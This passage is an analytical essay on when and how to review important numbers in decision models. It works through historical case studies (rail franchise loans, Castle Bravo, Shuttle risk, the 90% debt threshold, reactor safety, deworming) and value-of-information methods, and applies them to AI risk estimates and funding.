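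The two revenue figures came from different editions of a forecasting handbook. The Treasury had to approve the competition, but the inquiry heard that the choice of edition was too detailed for the Treasury to review.

On 27 June a committee of officials looked at several sets of results, some of which put Virgin's loan at zero, and then picked the final loan figures it thought appropriate rather than taking them straight from the model. Some of those present thought it odd to ask a lot from First and nothing from Virgin. They also discussed whether a larger loan would drive First out of the competition. None of the 14 people in the room mentioned that the department had promised bidders it would follow the model.

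That use of judgement then disappeared from the paperwork. A July paper for the committee described First's loan as reflecting "the view taken by the Department following the risk adjustments". The draft for a more senior committee mentioned only the risk adjustments. By 2 August the senior committee was reading that the 500 scenarios had determined the loan and kept the risk of bankruptcy to 4.4%. Officials told the minister the same before she approved the award.

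None of the competition's many reviews tested the loans. In November 2011 a "hostile review" covered the stations, the train service and the commercial terms, but apparently did not consider the loans. The department's internal auditors considered examining the competition while it was running, but officials objected and the auditors agreed to wait until it was over. In July 2012 a government review team gave the project a green rating without looking at how the department had set the loans, and senior officials relied heavily on that rating. The National Audit Office's *Lessons from cancelling the InterCity West Coast franchise competition* (2012) adds that the model got no extra quality checks when the department started using it for its new purpose.

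The department's law firm warned that the committee might have departed from the published method, and Virgin disputed its own loan, but the papers for the senior committee mentioned neither objection. Virgin couldn't check the calculation because the department had decided not to share the model, partly for fear that bidders would challenge it.

Virgin went to court, and the department discovered the errors while preparing its defence. It cancelled the competition in October. The Public Accounts Committee's *MPs publish report on the West Coast franchise competition* (2013) puts the direct cost at at least £50 million, most of it compensation to bidders. The department had spent only £1.9 million running the competition and saved money by not hiring financial advisers. The case led to new government rules on checking models.

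The Laidlaw inquiry took no view on whether First would have won without the errors. It also wasn't fully independent, because Laidlaw had attended the meeting that approved the invitation to bid. But an outside accountancy firm analysed the model, and the National Audit Office confirmed that the model contained a significant error.

### The Castle Bravo test

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Warrior Maven's *Those Who Witnessed Castle Bravo Looked Into Armageddon* reports that planners predicted a yield of about five megatons and used that figure to estimate fallout and set the exclusion zone for ships and people. The actual yield was 15 megatons.

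The prediction was based on calculations at the Los Alamos laboratory, which had designed the bomb. Few documents survive about how the laboratory later explained its mistake, and there seems to be no public record of an independent check before the test.

The usual explanation is that the designers overlooked one of the two kinds of lithium in the fuel. When neutrons hit lithium-6, they produce tritium, which makes the fusion reaction more powerful. The designers supposedly didn't realise how much tritium lithium-7 would also produce. This story appears in popular histories and in the laboratory's own documents.

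The lithium-7 explanation is false, according to Bates and Chadwick (2024) in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*. Both work at Los Alamos, where they simulated the explosion with the laboratory's modern computer codes and found that reactions in lithium-7 added little to the yield. At their request, the rival Livermore laboratory did its own calculation and got similar results. Bates and Chadwick suspect the real error was elsewhere, perhaps in the equations for how materials behave under extreme pressure, and think it may never be found.

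The lithium-7 figure was wrong. A paper published on the day of the test put the isotope's tritium-producing reaction at 50 millibarns, a unit physicists use for the likelihood of a nuclear reaction. By July, Los Alamos had raised its estimate to 325, close to the modern value of 302. The early figure covered only one way of producing tritium, which explains part of the gap. But the yield didn't depend much on lithium-7, so even an error of more than sixfold mattered little, and the figure was not load-bearing in the sense used for models of AI risk.

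No one properly checked the explanation itself for about 70 years. Bates and Chadwick give their detailed calculations in a separate laboratory report, so readers of the published paper have to rely on the agreement between the two laboratories.

Fallout from the test reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat with a crew of 23, one of whom died that year. A better prediction of the yield might not have prevented this, because the planners also misjudged where the wind would carry the fallout.

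### The odds of losing a Space Shuttle

By the mid-1980s, NASA was planning frequent Shuttle flights and had started taking passengers who weren't professional astronauts. Whether that was reasonable depended on the chance of losing the spacecraft. NASA's managers estimated this chance at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while engineers gave figures nearer to 1 in 100.

The physicist Richard Feynman examined the difference as a member of the commission that investigated the Challenger disaster. He explains in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that the managers' figure had no statistics behind it. In a safety document, NASA argued that because the Shuttle carried people, its chance of success "is necessarily very close to 1.0", and described this approach as engineering judgement instead of numerical probability.

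People outside management had made their own estimates. The range safety officer counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. Leaving out the early flights of new designs would give perhaps 1 in 50, and careful inspection might bring that below 1 in 100. The Shuttle had two such rockets, which roughly doubled the risk. NASA dismissed the comparison because the other rockets had no crew.

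Estimates for the Shuttle's main engines varied just as much:

| Source | Chance that the engines cause a failure |
|---|---|
| NASA managers | 1 in 100,000 |
| Engineers at the manufacturer | 1 in 10,000 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre | 1 in 300 |
| Independent engineer advising NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |

Feynman also made a rough estimate for the shuttle's main engines. They had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, but only three of those failures came in the second half of that period. He guessed that there would be at least one more unexpected failure in the next 250,000 seconds. Each engine runs for about 500 seconds per mission, so the chance of such a failure is about 1 in 500 per engine per mission, before counting problems that NASA already knew about.

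Managers also treated earlier successes as evidence of safety. Hot gas had burned into the rubber seals of the booster rockets on previous flights, in one case to a third of the seal's radius. Tests showed that a seal failed when cut one radius deep, so officials claimed a safety factor of three. But the designers had not expected the seals to burn at all. Feynman compared this to claiming a safety factor of three for a new bridge with a beam cracked a third of the way through.

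The Shuttle's 24 safe flights before the Challenger disaster were weak evidence that the risk was as low as managers claimed. If the chance of a loss on each flight was 1 in 100, as engineers estimated, the probability of 24 safe flights in a row was 79%. If it was 1 in 100,000, as managers estimated, the probability was almost 100%. The safe flights therefore favoured the managers' figure by only about 1.3 to 1. The loss of the next flight was a thousand times more likely on the engineers' figure.

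Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. The managers' estimate probably wasn't the immediate reason for launching that morning, since the argument was about how the seals would behave in the cold. Feynman thought the estimate's worst effect was to encourage ordinary citizens to fly. One of them, the teacher Christa McAuliffe, died in the accident. A test pilot might accept a risk of 1 in 100. When the programme ended in 2011, NASA had lost two Shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

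The managers' number would score 3 on the 0–4 checking scale, because several people had independently estimated the same quantity. Those estimates still didn't help, since nobody had to settle the disagreement before the next flight.

NASA handled the Shuttle's flight software very differently. A separate group tested each new version the way a customer looking for faults would, and the programmers treated any error the group found as serious. Only about six errors had ever reached that stage. By the time of the accident, managers were suggesting cuts to these tests because the tests had found so few errors.

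### The 90% debt threshold

After the 2008 financial crisis, governments had to decide how quickly to reduce their borrowing. In *Growth in a Time of Debt* (2010), the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff reported that growth was much lower in countries with public debt above 90% of GDP. They put average growth at −0.1% in years when debt exceeded that level, based on 20 advanced economies since 1946. Politicians who wanted spending cuts, including the US congressman Paul Ryan and the European commissioner Olli Rehn, cited the 90% threshold.

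The average rested on a spreadsheet that no outsider had examined. The paper appeared in a conference issue of an economics journal, whose articles don't go through the usual refereeing. Other economists had asked whether debt caused the low growth or the reverse, but they couldn't check the arithmetic.

Thomas Herndon, a graduate student at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, tried to reproduce the results for a class assignment and couldn't. Reinhart and Rogoff sent him the spreadsheet, and in April 2013 he published a critique with his teachers Michael Ash and Robert Pollin. They found that average growth above the threshold was 2.2%, and gave three main reasons for the difference:

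- A formula left out the first five countries in the alphabet, including Belgium, which had 25 years of high debt.
- The data left out some early post-war years of high debt in Australia, Canada and New Zealand.
- Every country counted equally, however many years of high debt it had had. Britain's 19 years at 2.4% had the same weight as one year in New Zealand, 1951, when the economy shrank by 7.6%.

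Herndon and colleagues published each country's average, so one can calculate what each correction does by itself.

| Correction | Average growth above 90% |
|---|---|
| None | −0.1% |
| Formula only | 0.3% |
| Missing years only | 1.4% |
| Equal weight for every year only | 1.7% |
| All three | 2.2% |

The mistake in the spreadsheet formula became famous, but correcting it hardly changes the result. Most of the error came from New Zealand's one bad year, which had a large effect only because the country's other four high-debt years were missing and countries were weighted equally. With those four years included, New Zealand's average is 2.6%. If every year counts equally, one bad year among 71 makes little difference. With the formula corrected and the missing years restored, weighting countries equally gives 1.9%, so the disputed weighting would hardly have mattered with complete data.

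Reinhart and Rogoff admitted the formula error but defended their weighting. They said they hadn't finished checking the missing data when they wrote the paper, and denied leaving it out on purpose. They also pointed out that their paper had reported a median of 1.6% beside the average, and that their critics still found slower growth at high debt. The new results do show slower growth, with an average of 3.2% when debt is between 60% and 90% of GDP and 2.2% when it is higher. But they don't show a sudden collapse at 90%, since growth averages 2.4% for debt between 90% and 120% of GDP and 1.6% for debt above that.

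Nobody knows how much harm the error did. Many governments had already decided to cut spending and might have done so without the paper. The number was prominent in the debate, but that doesn't show that decisions depended on it.

### The Reactor Safety Study

In the early 1970s the US government was licensing large numbers of nuclear power plants and needed to know how dangerous they were. A team led by MIT engineer Norman Rasmussen published the *Reactor Safety Study* in 1975. It estimated about a 1 in 20,000 chance per year of operation that a reactor core would melt. The executive summary compared the danger from 100 reactors to that from meteorites.

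The team had very few accidents to count, so it drew diagrams of how pumps, valves and operators could fail, estimated the chance of each failure and combined the estimates. It put the uncertainty in its final probabilities at a factor of five in either direction.

Physicists and government agencies had commented on a draft, but critics remained unconvinced. After pressure from Congress, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission asked seven experts, led by the physicist Harold Lewis, to review the study. They reported in September 1978 that they couldn't tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, but that the error bounds were "greatly understated".

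One reason was how the team handled failures with a shared cause. Suppose two valves each fail one time in 1,000. If they fail independently, both fail together one time in a million. If whatever breaks one always breaks the other, both fail together one time in 1,000. When the team didn't know where the true rate fell between these limits, it often used their geometric mean, here about 1 in 32,000. That figure could be about 30 times too high or too low, and it comes from a convention rather than evidence about valves.

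The Lewis committee also found that the study was hard to follow and that its executive summary described it poorly. But the committee praised the method and wanted regulators to use it more, for instance to decide which safety problems deserved the most attention. In January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its endorsement of the summary and said it no longer considered the estimate of overall risk reliable.

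Two months later, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The accident began with minor faults, and a stuck valve and operator mistakes made it much worse. The *Reactor Safety Study* had found that small leaks and human error contributed more to the risk than the large pipe breaks that most concerned regulators. It had identified an important weakness, even though its estimate of the total risk was unreliable.

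Later experience doesn't settle whether the total was right. By the end of 2011, power reactors worldwide had run for about 14,500 reactor-years, and five large cores had melted: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. That is about one melt per 2,900 reactor-years, which is outside the study's range. Counting Fukushima's three as one accident gives about one per 4,800, just inside the range. The study also covered only American reactors of two designs.

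The review cost little compared with a nuclear plant, but it came almost three years after the summary began circulating.

### Deworming and GiveWell

For years GiveWell had to decide whether to recommend charities that treat schoolchildren for parasitic worms. The treatment costs about a dollar or less per child per year. The most important number is how much more treated children earn as adults, which GiveWell estimates in its model at about 11% before any adjustment.

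The figure comes from a single experiment. In the late 1990s a charity treated children at 75 schools in western Kenya, starting two or three years earlier at some schools than at others. The economists Edward Miguel and Michael Kremer found that treatment reduced absence from school, and later surveys found higher incomes among those treated for longer. Cochrane, a network that assesses medical evidence, reviewed many other trials and found little or no effect on children's health and school results. It would be surprising if a treatment with such small effects in childhood greatly increased adult incomes.

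Miguel and Kremer gave their data to epidemiologists in London, who published two re-analyses in 2015. They found several mistakes, including a programming error that had exaggerated the benefit to children at schools a few kilometres away. The effect on attendance at the treated schools remained after the corrections, but it looked weaker when the epidemiologists used different statistical methods. Miguel, Kremer and a colleague argued that these methods were unsuitable for the experiment.

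The dispute got a lot of press coverage, but most of it was about attendance, which had little direct weight in GiveWell's decision. The income data came from later surveys. The re-analyses mattered to GiveWell mainly as a test of how reliable the original experiment was.

GiveWell multiplied the income effect by 0.13 to account for its doubts. It expected the true effect to be small, given the weak results for health, and treated the experiment as one noisy piece of evidence. This adjustment reduces the 11% rise in income to about 1.4%. The treatment is so cheap that even this gain could be worth paying for if it lasts through a working life.

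The discount itself strongly affects the result. A charity that looks ten times as good as giving cash with a discount of 0.13 would look 77 times as good without it, and only about four times as good if the right figure were 0.05. The discount depends on judgement, but GiveWell publishes it in its model, so anyone can try a different value.

In 2022 another charity evaluator, the Happier Lives Institute, criticized a different input to GiveWell's deworming estimate. GiveWell had assumed that the income gains from deworming would stay constant for decades, but the Kenyan surveys suggested that they shrank over time. GiveWell agreed and paid the institute $20,000. It expected the correction to lower its estimate by 10% to 30%, and calculated that it would have granted $2 million to $8 million less to deworming if it had known. That year it also removed deworming from its list of top charities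 because it now wanted more certainty for that list, but it continued to consider deworming for other grants.

A major report on global health priorities estimated that one type of deworming cost $3.41 per year of healthy life gained. In 2011, GiveWell obtained the spreadsheet behind the estimate and found five mistakes. Correcting them raised the estimate to about $326, nearly a hundred times as much.

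### Patterns across the cases

| Pattern | Cases that fit | Cases that don't clearly fit |
|---|---|---|
| Qualifications disappeared before the number reached decision-makers | Rail, reactors, debt | Shuttle, Bravo, deworming |
| Reviews took place but didn't test the number | Rail, Shuttle | Bravo, debt, reactors, deworming |
| Somebody had raised doubts early | Rail, Shuttle, debt, reactors, deworming | Bravo |
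| The best-known error wasn't the most important | Rail, Bravo, debt, deworming | Shuttle, reactors |

The rail case is the clearest example of lost qualifications, because the successive drafts survive. In the reactor study, the executive summary made the results look firmer than the full analysis did. Reinhart and Rogoff's median was lost mostly outside their paper, when politicians quoted the threshold without it. The Shuttle case fits less well, because the managers seem to have produced their own number. The problem there was that they didn't accept what the engineers below them knew. Anyone who receives a number from another team should therefore check the original wording and also ask the people who do the technical work for their own estimate.

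A review of a whole project can do more harm than good for a particular number if people think it covered that number. The green rating reassured the rail department's senior officials about loans that the reviewers hadn't looked at. NASA's preflight reviewers accepted seals that had burned, on the grounds that earlier flights had survived. Reviewers can reduce this risk by listing which numbers they recalculated and which they took as given.

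Early doubts are weaker evidence than they seem, because almost every large project has critics, and many of them are wrong or have something to gain, as Virgin did when it was trying to win a contract. The doubts that deserved the most attention were specific enough to test, such as the law firm's question about whether the committee had followed the published method.

The difference between famous errors and important ones matters most when choosing what to review. People remember the error that is easiest to explain. In the rail case, the Public Accounts Committee mentioned the failure to allow for inflation, but the revenue assumption probably did at least as much damage. The debt paper is known for its spreadsheet error, but correcting it adds only 0.4 percentage points to average growth. Lithium-7 had almost nothing to do with Bravo's yield. A reviewer who finds a mistake should recalculate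 the result before deciding how much the mistake matters, then keep looking for others.

Access to data and models also affected whether people found errors. Herndon and GiveWell each found errors soon after obtaining someone else's spreadsheet, and the London epidemiologists needed the Kenyan data for their check. Virgin had a strong motive to check the rail model but couldn't get it. A fatal accident exposed the error in the Shuttle estimate.

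### How common such failures are

These cases can't show how often an unchecked number leads to harm. People hold inquiries after failures, not after an unchecked number turns out to be right, and they tell the most striking stories most often. Suppose 1,000 decisions each rest on an unchecked number. If 50 of the numbers are wrong enough to change the decision and five lead to an inquiry, a reader of the five reports learns nothing about the other 995. The Laidlaw inquiry couldn't be certain that the flaws it found were confined to one competition, but it warned against assuming that they were common in the department or the rest of government.

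Lost qualifications are a useful warning only if they are rarer in projects that go well. Suppose 5% of projects fail, and qualifications get lost in 80% of those. If they also get lost in 60% of successful projects, finding a lost qualification raises the probability of failure only from 5% to 6.6%. If they get lost in just 10% of successful projects, the probability rises to about 30%. Inquiries into failures can provide the 80% figure but not the rate for successful projects. The Shuttle's software offers a rare comparison within the same organisation, and it supports independent testing, although software is also easier to test repeatedly than a rocket.

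The best way to find out how common errors are is to check numbers chosen without knowing whether they were right. The economists Andrew Chang and Phillip Li did something similar in 2015 with 67 papers from 13 economics journals. They could reproduce the main results of only a third without the authors' help, and of about half with it, leaving out papers whose data or software they couldn't obtain. But many attempts failed because data or code was missing, so the results don't show how many papers were wrong, and most of the papers probably never determined a decision. Nobody seems to have taken a random sample of the numbers that AI risk models depend on most and estimated each one again.

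## Deciding how much review each number should get

An analyst who knows each number's decision weight and how much it has been checked must still decide how much to spend on reviewing it. The expected value of partial perfect information (EVPPI) can't determine that amount, because it assumes that someone learns the number's true value. Real reviewers can be wrong, report too late or fail to settle the question.

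### What an imperfect review is worth

The expected value of sample information (EVSI) is how much better a decision would be, on average, after a particular study or review that may give the wrong answer. If r is the result that the reviewers report, then

EVSI = E[ maxₐ E[ V(a, x) | r ] ] − maxₐ E[ V(a, x) ]

This is the formula for the EVPPI, except that the decision-maker learns r instead of the true value of an input.

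The funder is choosing between an AI safety programme worth 10 on average and an alternative worth 8. The programme's effectiveness, e, is equally likely to be 0 or 0.2. Suppose reviewers report the true value of e 80% of the time, whether it is 0 or 0.2.

1. The reviewers report 0.2 in 80% of the cases where e is 0.2 and in 20% of the cases where it is 0. Overall, they report 0.2 half the time.
2. After that report, the chance that e really is 0.2 is (0.5 × 0.8) / 0.5 = 80%. The programme is then worth 0.8 × 20 = 16 on average, so the funder chooses it.
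3. After a report of 0, the chance that e is 0.2 is only 20%. The programme is worth 0.2 × 20 = 4, so the funder takes the alternative and gets 8.
4. The two reports are equally likely, so the funder gets (16 + 8) / 2 = 12 on average. Without the review the average is 10, so the EVSI is 2.

If a review of the risk, p, is right only 80% of the time, it is worth less. After a report of 15%, the programme is worth 0.8 × 15 + 0.2 × 5 = 13. After a report of 5%, it is worth 7, just below the alternative's 8. The average is (13 + 8) / 2 = 10.5, so the EVSI is 0.5.

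| Chance that the report is right | EVSI for effectiveness | EVSI for risk |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0 | 0 |
| 70% | 1 | 0 |
| 80% | 2 | 0.5 |
| 90% | 3 | 1 |
| 100% (the EVPPI) | 4 | 1.5 |

Reviewers who are right 60% of the time provide some evidence, but not enough to improve the decision. Even if they report that effectiveness is 0, the programme's expected value is still 8, the same as the alternative's.

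Reviewer accuracy can also change the order of the two inputs. If reviewers of effectiveness are right 60% of the time and reviewers of risk are right 80% of the time, the funder should review risk, even though effectiveness has the higher EVPPI. This could easily happen with AI safety, where the effect of spending is hard to measure.

Delay lowers the review's value further. If waiting for the effectiveness review reduced the value of either option by a tenth, the funder would get 12 × 0.9 = 10.8 on average, and the review would be worth 0.8 instead of 2. If the review had a 50% chance of being inconclusive, it would be worth 1 even without delay.

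Like EVPPIs, EVSIs can't simply be added together. Both reviews together, at 80% accuracy, are worth 2, the same as the effectiveness review alone, so the analyst should recalculate after commissioning each review.

A study is worth paying for if its expected value of sample information (EVSI) exceeds its cost, and Jackson and colleagues recommend choosing the sample size that maximizes EVSI minus cost. The same rule can be used to decide how thorough a review should be. Suppose an 80% accurate review of effectiveness has an EVSI of 2.0 and costs 0.5, while a 90% accurate one has an EVSI of 3.0 and costs 1.8. The funder should buy the less accurate review, because its net value is 1.5, compared with 1.2 for the other.

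Heath and colleagues point out that the EVPPI is still useful as an upper limit. The EVPPI calculated from Jones's model for the effectiveness of safety spending is $7.50 per $100, so no review of that number could be worth more than $7.5 million to a $100 million programme. If the cheapest possible review costs more than a number's EVPPI, the analyst doesn't need to calculate an EVSI.

### Looking for mistakes

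EVSI covers only the doubt that an analyst has put into the probability distributions. Few analysts include the chance that they copied a figure wrongly or confused two units. A range drawn around Hazem's mistaken 0.75% risk of AI catastrophe, for example, would probably not have reached the 25% in the source. For mistakes like this, a simpler formula is enough:

net value of a check = m × d × L − c

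Here m is the chance of a material error (one big enough to change the decision), d is the chance that the check finds it, L is the loss avoided by correcting it, and c is the cost of the check, including any delay. If m is 5%, d is 60%, L is $2 million and c is $20,000, the check has a net value of $60,000 − $20,000 = $40,000.

GiveWell awarded a $20,000 prize for a criticism of its deworming estimate that would have led it to withhold $2 million to $8 million from deworming. The loss avoided is only the extra good that money could have done elsewhere. If other grants would have done 10% more good, the correction was worth $200,000 to $800,000. Paying $20,000 in advance for such a check would then have been worthwhile if it had at least a 10% chance of finding an error worth $200,000, or a 2.5% chance of finding one worth $800,000.

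Earlier scrutiny lowers m. If a first check finds nothing, the chance that a material error remains is

m × (1 − d) / (1 − m × d)

which in the first example is 0.05 × 0.4 / 0.97, or about 2.1%. A second check, with the same cost and the same chance of finding an error, is worth about $25,000 − $20,000 = $5,000. After a second clean result m is about 0.8%, and a third check would cost $10,000 more than it was worth.

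This calculation assumes that the second reviewer has the same chance of finding an error the first one missed as the first reviewer had. A second reviewer who repeats the same method probably has a lower chance. A reviewer who never looked at the number has a d of zero, so the green rating in the rail franchise case should not have reassured anyone about the loans. Independent estimates that contradict each other don't lower m either, since at least one of them must be wrong.

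Organisations rarely know d, but they could estimate it by planting errors. *The AQuA Book* (Government Analysis Function, 2025), the British government's guide to checking analysis, describes training sessions in which the energy department gives staff a model with planted errors. Counting how many of these errors they find would give a rough figure for d, although planted errors may be easier to find than real ones.

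### From values to a budget

Suppose a funder is considering a $10 million grant and reviewers cost $1,000 a day. All the figures in the table are invented. The gain from the new estimates and from the survey is an EVSI, and the gain from the source check is m × d × L.

| Number | EVPPI | Checking so far (0–4) | Best available review | Expected gain | Cost | Buy it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
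| Effectiveness of the programme | $400,000 | 0 | A panel makes a new estimate | $120,000 | $60,000 | Yes |
| Probability of catastrophe | $150,000 | 3 | Another survey | $30,000 | $80,000 | No |
| Running costs | $20,000 | 0 | Someone traces the figure to its source | $8,000 | $2,000 | Yes |
| Discount rate | $0 | 0 | A panel makes a new estimate | $0 | $60,000 | No |

The probability of catastrophe matters a lot to this decision, but people have already surveyed it several times and another survey would add little. Nobody has checked the discount rate, but no plausible value would change the grant. The running costs get a review despite their low EVPPI because tracing a source takes little effort.

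### What triggers closer review

Institutions that match review to consequences mostly use categories instead of calculating the value of review. After the rail franchise failure, the senior Treasury official Nicholas Macpherson examined how British departments check their models. HM Treasury's *Review of quality assurance of Government analytical models* (2013) classifies a model as business critical based on how much it drives important funding decisions, how essential it is to a department's plans and how much damage an error could do.

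Macpherson found no "iron rule" for how much checking a model needs. He suggested considering an outside audit when a model is very complex, when it supports a critical decision, when its staff or the way officials use it has changed, or when its makers might all think alike. He wrote that auditing the calculations is expensive but usually necessary only once, while someone should do a quicker check that the results are reasonable each time the model is used.

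The Government Analysis Function now asks departments to combine the likelihood of an error with its effect, which resembles m × L with rough bands in place of numbers. Analysts can seldom reduce the effect, so extra checks have to reduce the likelihood. Two of the Function's other recommendations suit AI risk especially well. Analysts should log every assumption with its effect and reliability, and an analysis that supports many decisions, such as the widely reused AI Impacts survey figures, may need more checking than any one of those decisions would justify.

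On 17 April 2026, three US banking regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on models, as one of them, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), announced in *Model Risk Management* (2026). The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, ties the rigour of checking to a model's materiality, which depends on its purpose and on how much the bank's decisions rely on it. For models that don't matter much, a bank may only need to list them and watch for changes in how people use them.

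The regulators exclude simple spreadsheet arithmetic from their definition of a model, so Carlsmith's multiplication of six probabilities would probably not qualify, even if an important decision rested on it. This would be a poor rule for AI risk, because the arithmetic is often simple and the problem is in the inputs.

The US Office of Management and Budget's *Final Information Quality Bulletin for Peer Review* (2005), which still seems to be in force, requires agencies to arrange peer review of scientific information that will clearly affect important decisions. Stricter rules apply to a scientific assessment that could have an impact of more than $500 million in any year, or that is novel, controversial or likely to set a precedent. Shulman and Thornley propose AI spending of up to $10 billion over a decade, which could average $1 billion a year, so the stricter rules would apply to an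 official assessment supporting it. They wouldn't apply to a paper by an independent economist unless an agency adopted its findings.

OMB also tells agencies to take account of earlier reviews and to weigh the benefits of a new one against its costs, including delay. Publication in a journal isn't always enough, because the journal's reviewers may not have asked the question that matters to the agency. OMB suggests that reviewers consider value-of-information analyses to see which uncertainties more research could reduce.

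In nuclear safety, whether a risk assessment needs peer review depends on how the operator wants to use it. An American plant that uses one to justify a change to its licence normally has to show that peers have reviewed it against an industry standard. Under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 2020 guidance, routine data updates don't require another peer review, but a new method does. This distinction is sensible for AI models too, since their authors often change how a model works but keep its name.

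### Who counts as independent

In British government departments, someone other than the analyst must formally check the work. How independent that person should be depends on the importance and complexity of the analysis, and a colleague in the same department can be enough.

Under Federal Reserve guidance, American banks need reviewers with the right expertise, enough independence to be objective, and enough standing to get changes made. The guidance bases the quality of a check on its rigour rather than on the reviewers' place in the organisation. The engineers who disputed NASA's estimate of the Shuttle's risk had the expertise but not the standing to make managers change the number.

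OMB has the strictest rule on who can review. For the most influential assessments, an agency can't use its own staff as reviewers, and it can use scientists from elsewhere in the same government department only in rare cases. It should also avoid using the same reviewers repeatedly. Consulting contracts with the agency may compromise a reviewer, but research grants generally don't if the scientist chose the topic and won the grant in a peer-reviewed competition. That reasoning is weaker in AI safety when a few grantmakers choose the recipients themselves, so an analyst should record who funds each reviewer.

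Nuclear reviewers can't assess parts of a study that they worked on, but they often come from other companies in the same industry. They know the subject well and may share its assumptions. The same is true of AI safety researchers who review each other's estimates.

### Whether the rules work

The best evidence comes from Britain, and it is mixed. In late 2012, government departments listed just under 500 business-critical models. All had undergone at least some developer testing or peer review, but only about a third had had an internal or external audit. By the time of the National Audit Office's *Financial modelling in government* (2022), departments listed 962 such models, but they used at least six different definitions, so the two totals aren't comparable.

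The auditors looked closely at 12 models in four departments. In one department all the second reviewers worked in the same team as the model's analysts, and in two others most did. Some models in use had not met their department's standards. Officials blamed a shortage of skilled reviewers, poor documentation and managers who allowed too little time.

The auditors also found errors of £800 million and £45 million in two models behind one department's 2020–21 accounts. Colleagues had already reviewed both calculations, but nobody outside the modelling teams had. This is good evidence that outside reviewers can find large errors that a modelling team misses. It doesn't show that the rules have made errors rarer, because nobody counted errors before and after the rules took effect. The department corrected the accounts before publishing them, and the National Audit Office doesn't say whether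 either error would have changed a decision.

Neither the OCC's announcement nor the new guidance for banks gives figures on how many errors the checks catch. Banks may now follow the guidance less closely. According to the law firm Davis Polk, examiners long treated the 2011 guidance as if it were law, whereas the new text isn't enforceable and regulators won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it. Regulators can still act if poor control of models leads to unsafe practices.

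OMB requires agencies to report how many reviews they held, how often they waived or delayed one, and how many public comments they received on their plans. These figures measure activity, but the number of material errors found per review would be more useful because it would help estimate m × d.

Reviewers of nuclear risk assessments record problems that the operator then has to resolve. The Lewis committee's review of the *Reactor Safety Study* showed that outsiders can find serious faults in these assessments. But core melts are too rare for anyone to tell whether reviewed assessments predict accidents better than unreviewed ones.

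All four systems mainly apply to whole models or reports, so someone who adopts one for AI risk should add a list of the numbers that reviewers must check individually.

### Rules for AI risk estimates

AI developers often have no risk estimate for outsiders to review. Murray and colleagues point out the leading companies' safety frameworks set thresholds for what a model can do, not for how much harm it is likely to cause. Aviation regulators, by contrast, limit failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing to fewer than one per billion flight hours.

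The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce the serious risks those models pose. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025. Signatories agree to have independent evaluators test their models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer can't find a qualified evaluator. This requirement covers the tests but apparently not the developer's estimate of harm based on them.

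California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires large developers to publish how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but doesn't require them to use any. Some companies have voluntarily gone further. METR reviewed Anthropic's 2025 report on the risk of sabotage by its models, and Anthropic's policy of February 2026 provides for outside review of its risk reports in some circumstances. But a developer can usually act on a risk estimate that no outsider has checked. The new bank guidance doesn't address this, because it excludes generative AI and AI agents.

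### Deadlines, scarce reviewers and flawed rankings

EVSI accounts for the possibility that nobody can learn some of the most important numbers in time. If no reviewer could judge effectiveness with better than 60% accuracy, the funder should spend nothing on a new effectiveness estimate and instead work on making the decision easier to reverse, for example by paying for the programme in stages. A quick check for mistakes may still be worthwhile, since even a number that nobody can verify can contain a typing error.

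A late review can also be worth doing if the decision will come up again. Suppose the funder makes the same choice every year for five years and the effectiveness review takes one year. The review can't help with the first choice, but it adds 2 to each of the other four. OMB lets an agency with an unavoidable deadline publish first and hold the review as soon as it can afterwards. Banks that use a model before anyone has checked it should limit its use or watch its performance more closely. Neither approach helps much with a decision that can't be undone, such as releasing a dangerous AI system.

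Reviewers are also scarce, especially those who know both AI and a particular kind of risk. When their time is the limit rather than money, the analyst should compare the gain per day of review. In the budget table, tracing the running costs takes two days and gains $4,000 a day, the panel takes 60 days and gains $2,000 a day, and the survey takes 80 days and gains less than $400 a day. An analyst with only 30 days of reviewers' time should trace the running costs and look for a smaller review of effectiveness.

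The hardest objection to answer is that the ranking comes from the model under review, so giving a number too narrow a range can rank it too low to get the review it needs. Reviewers can reduce this risk by checking the model's structure and input ranges before anything is ranked. OMB likewise recommends that outsiders review the choice of data and the model's design before an agency invests in running the model.

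An analyst can also set aside perhaps a fifth of the review budget to check randomly chosen low-ranked numbers. A few clean results shouldn't be too reassuring. If one in ten of these numbers contained a material error, 20 random checks would still find none 12% of the time. But finding even one material error would be a good reason to distrust the ranking and redo it with wider ranges.

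## Carrying out an external review

Outsiders have reviewed AI risk estimates in several ways, and each tends to catch different mistakes, so once a funder has decided to pay for a review, someone has to choose which kind.

| Form of review | Good at finding | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioned reviewers read a report and answer questions | Weak premises and missing arguments | Errors in data or code that the reviewers never open |
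| A prize for changing a funder's mind | Arguments the funder hasn't met | Dull errors, and any number outside the prize question |
| Public criticism, with the model's code available | Bugs, and differences between the code and its description | Errors that nobody has a motive to look for |
| Independent re-estimation, without sight of the original figure | How far apart informed estimates really are | The reasons they differ |
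| Paid evaluation of a published paper | Faults in its methods and evidence | The one number a decision depends on, unless the client asks about it |

Nobody seems to have tried all five forms on the same number, so the table is a judgement based on how each one works and on a few cases.

Hiding the original figure matters because people who have seen a number tend to stay close to it, which psychologists call anchoring. Suppose a model uses 40% for some step, the decision changes at 20%, and a reviewer working alone would say 10%. If seeing the 40% pulls the reviewer halfway towards it, they say 25%. That is still above 20%, so the review appears to support a decision that it should have overturned. Hiding the figure until the reviewer has answered takes almost no effort, but it is impossible when everyone in the field already knows the figure.

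### Setting up the review

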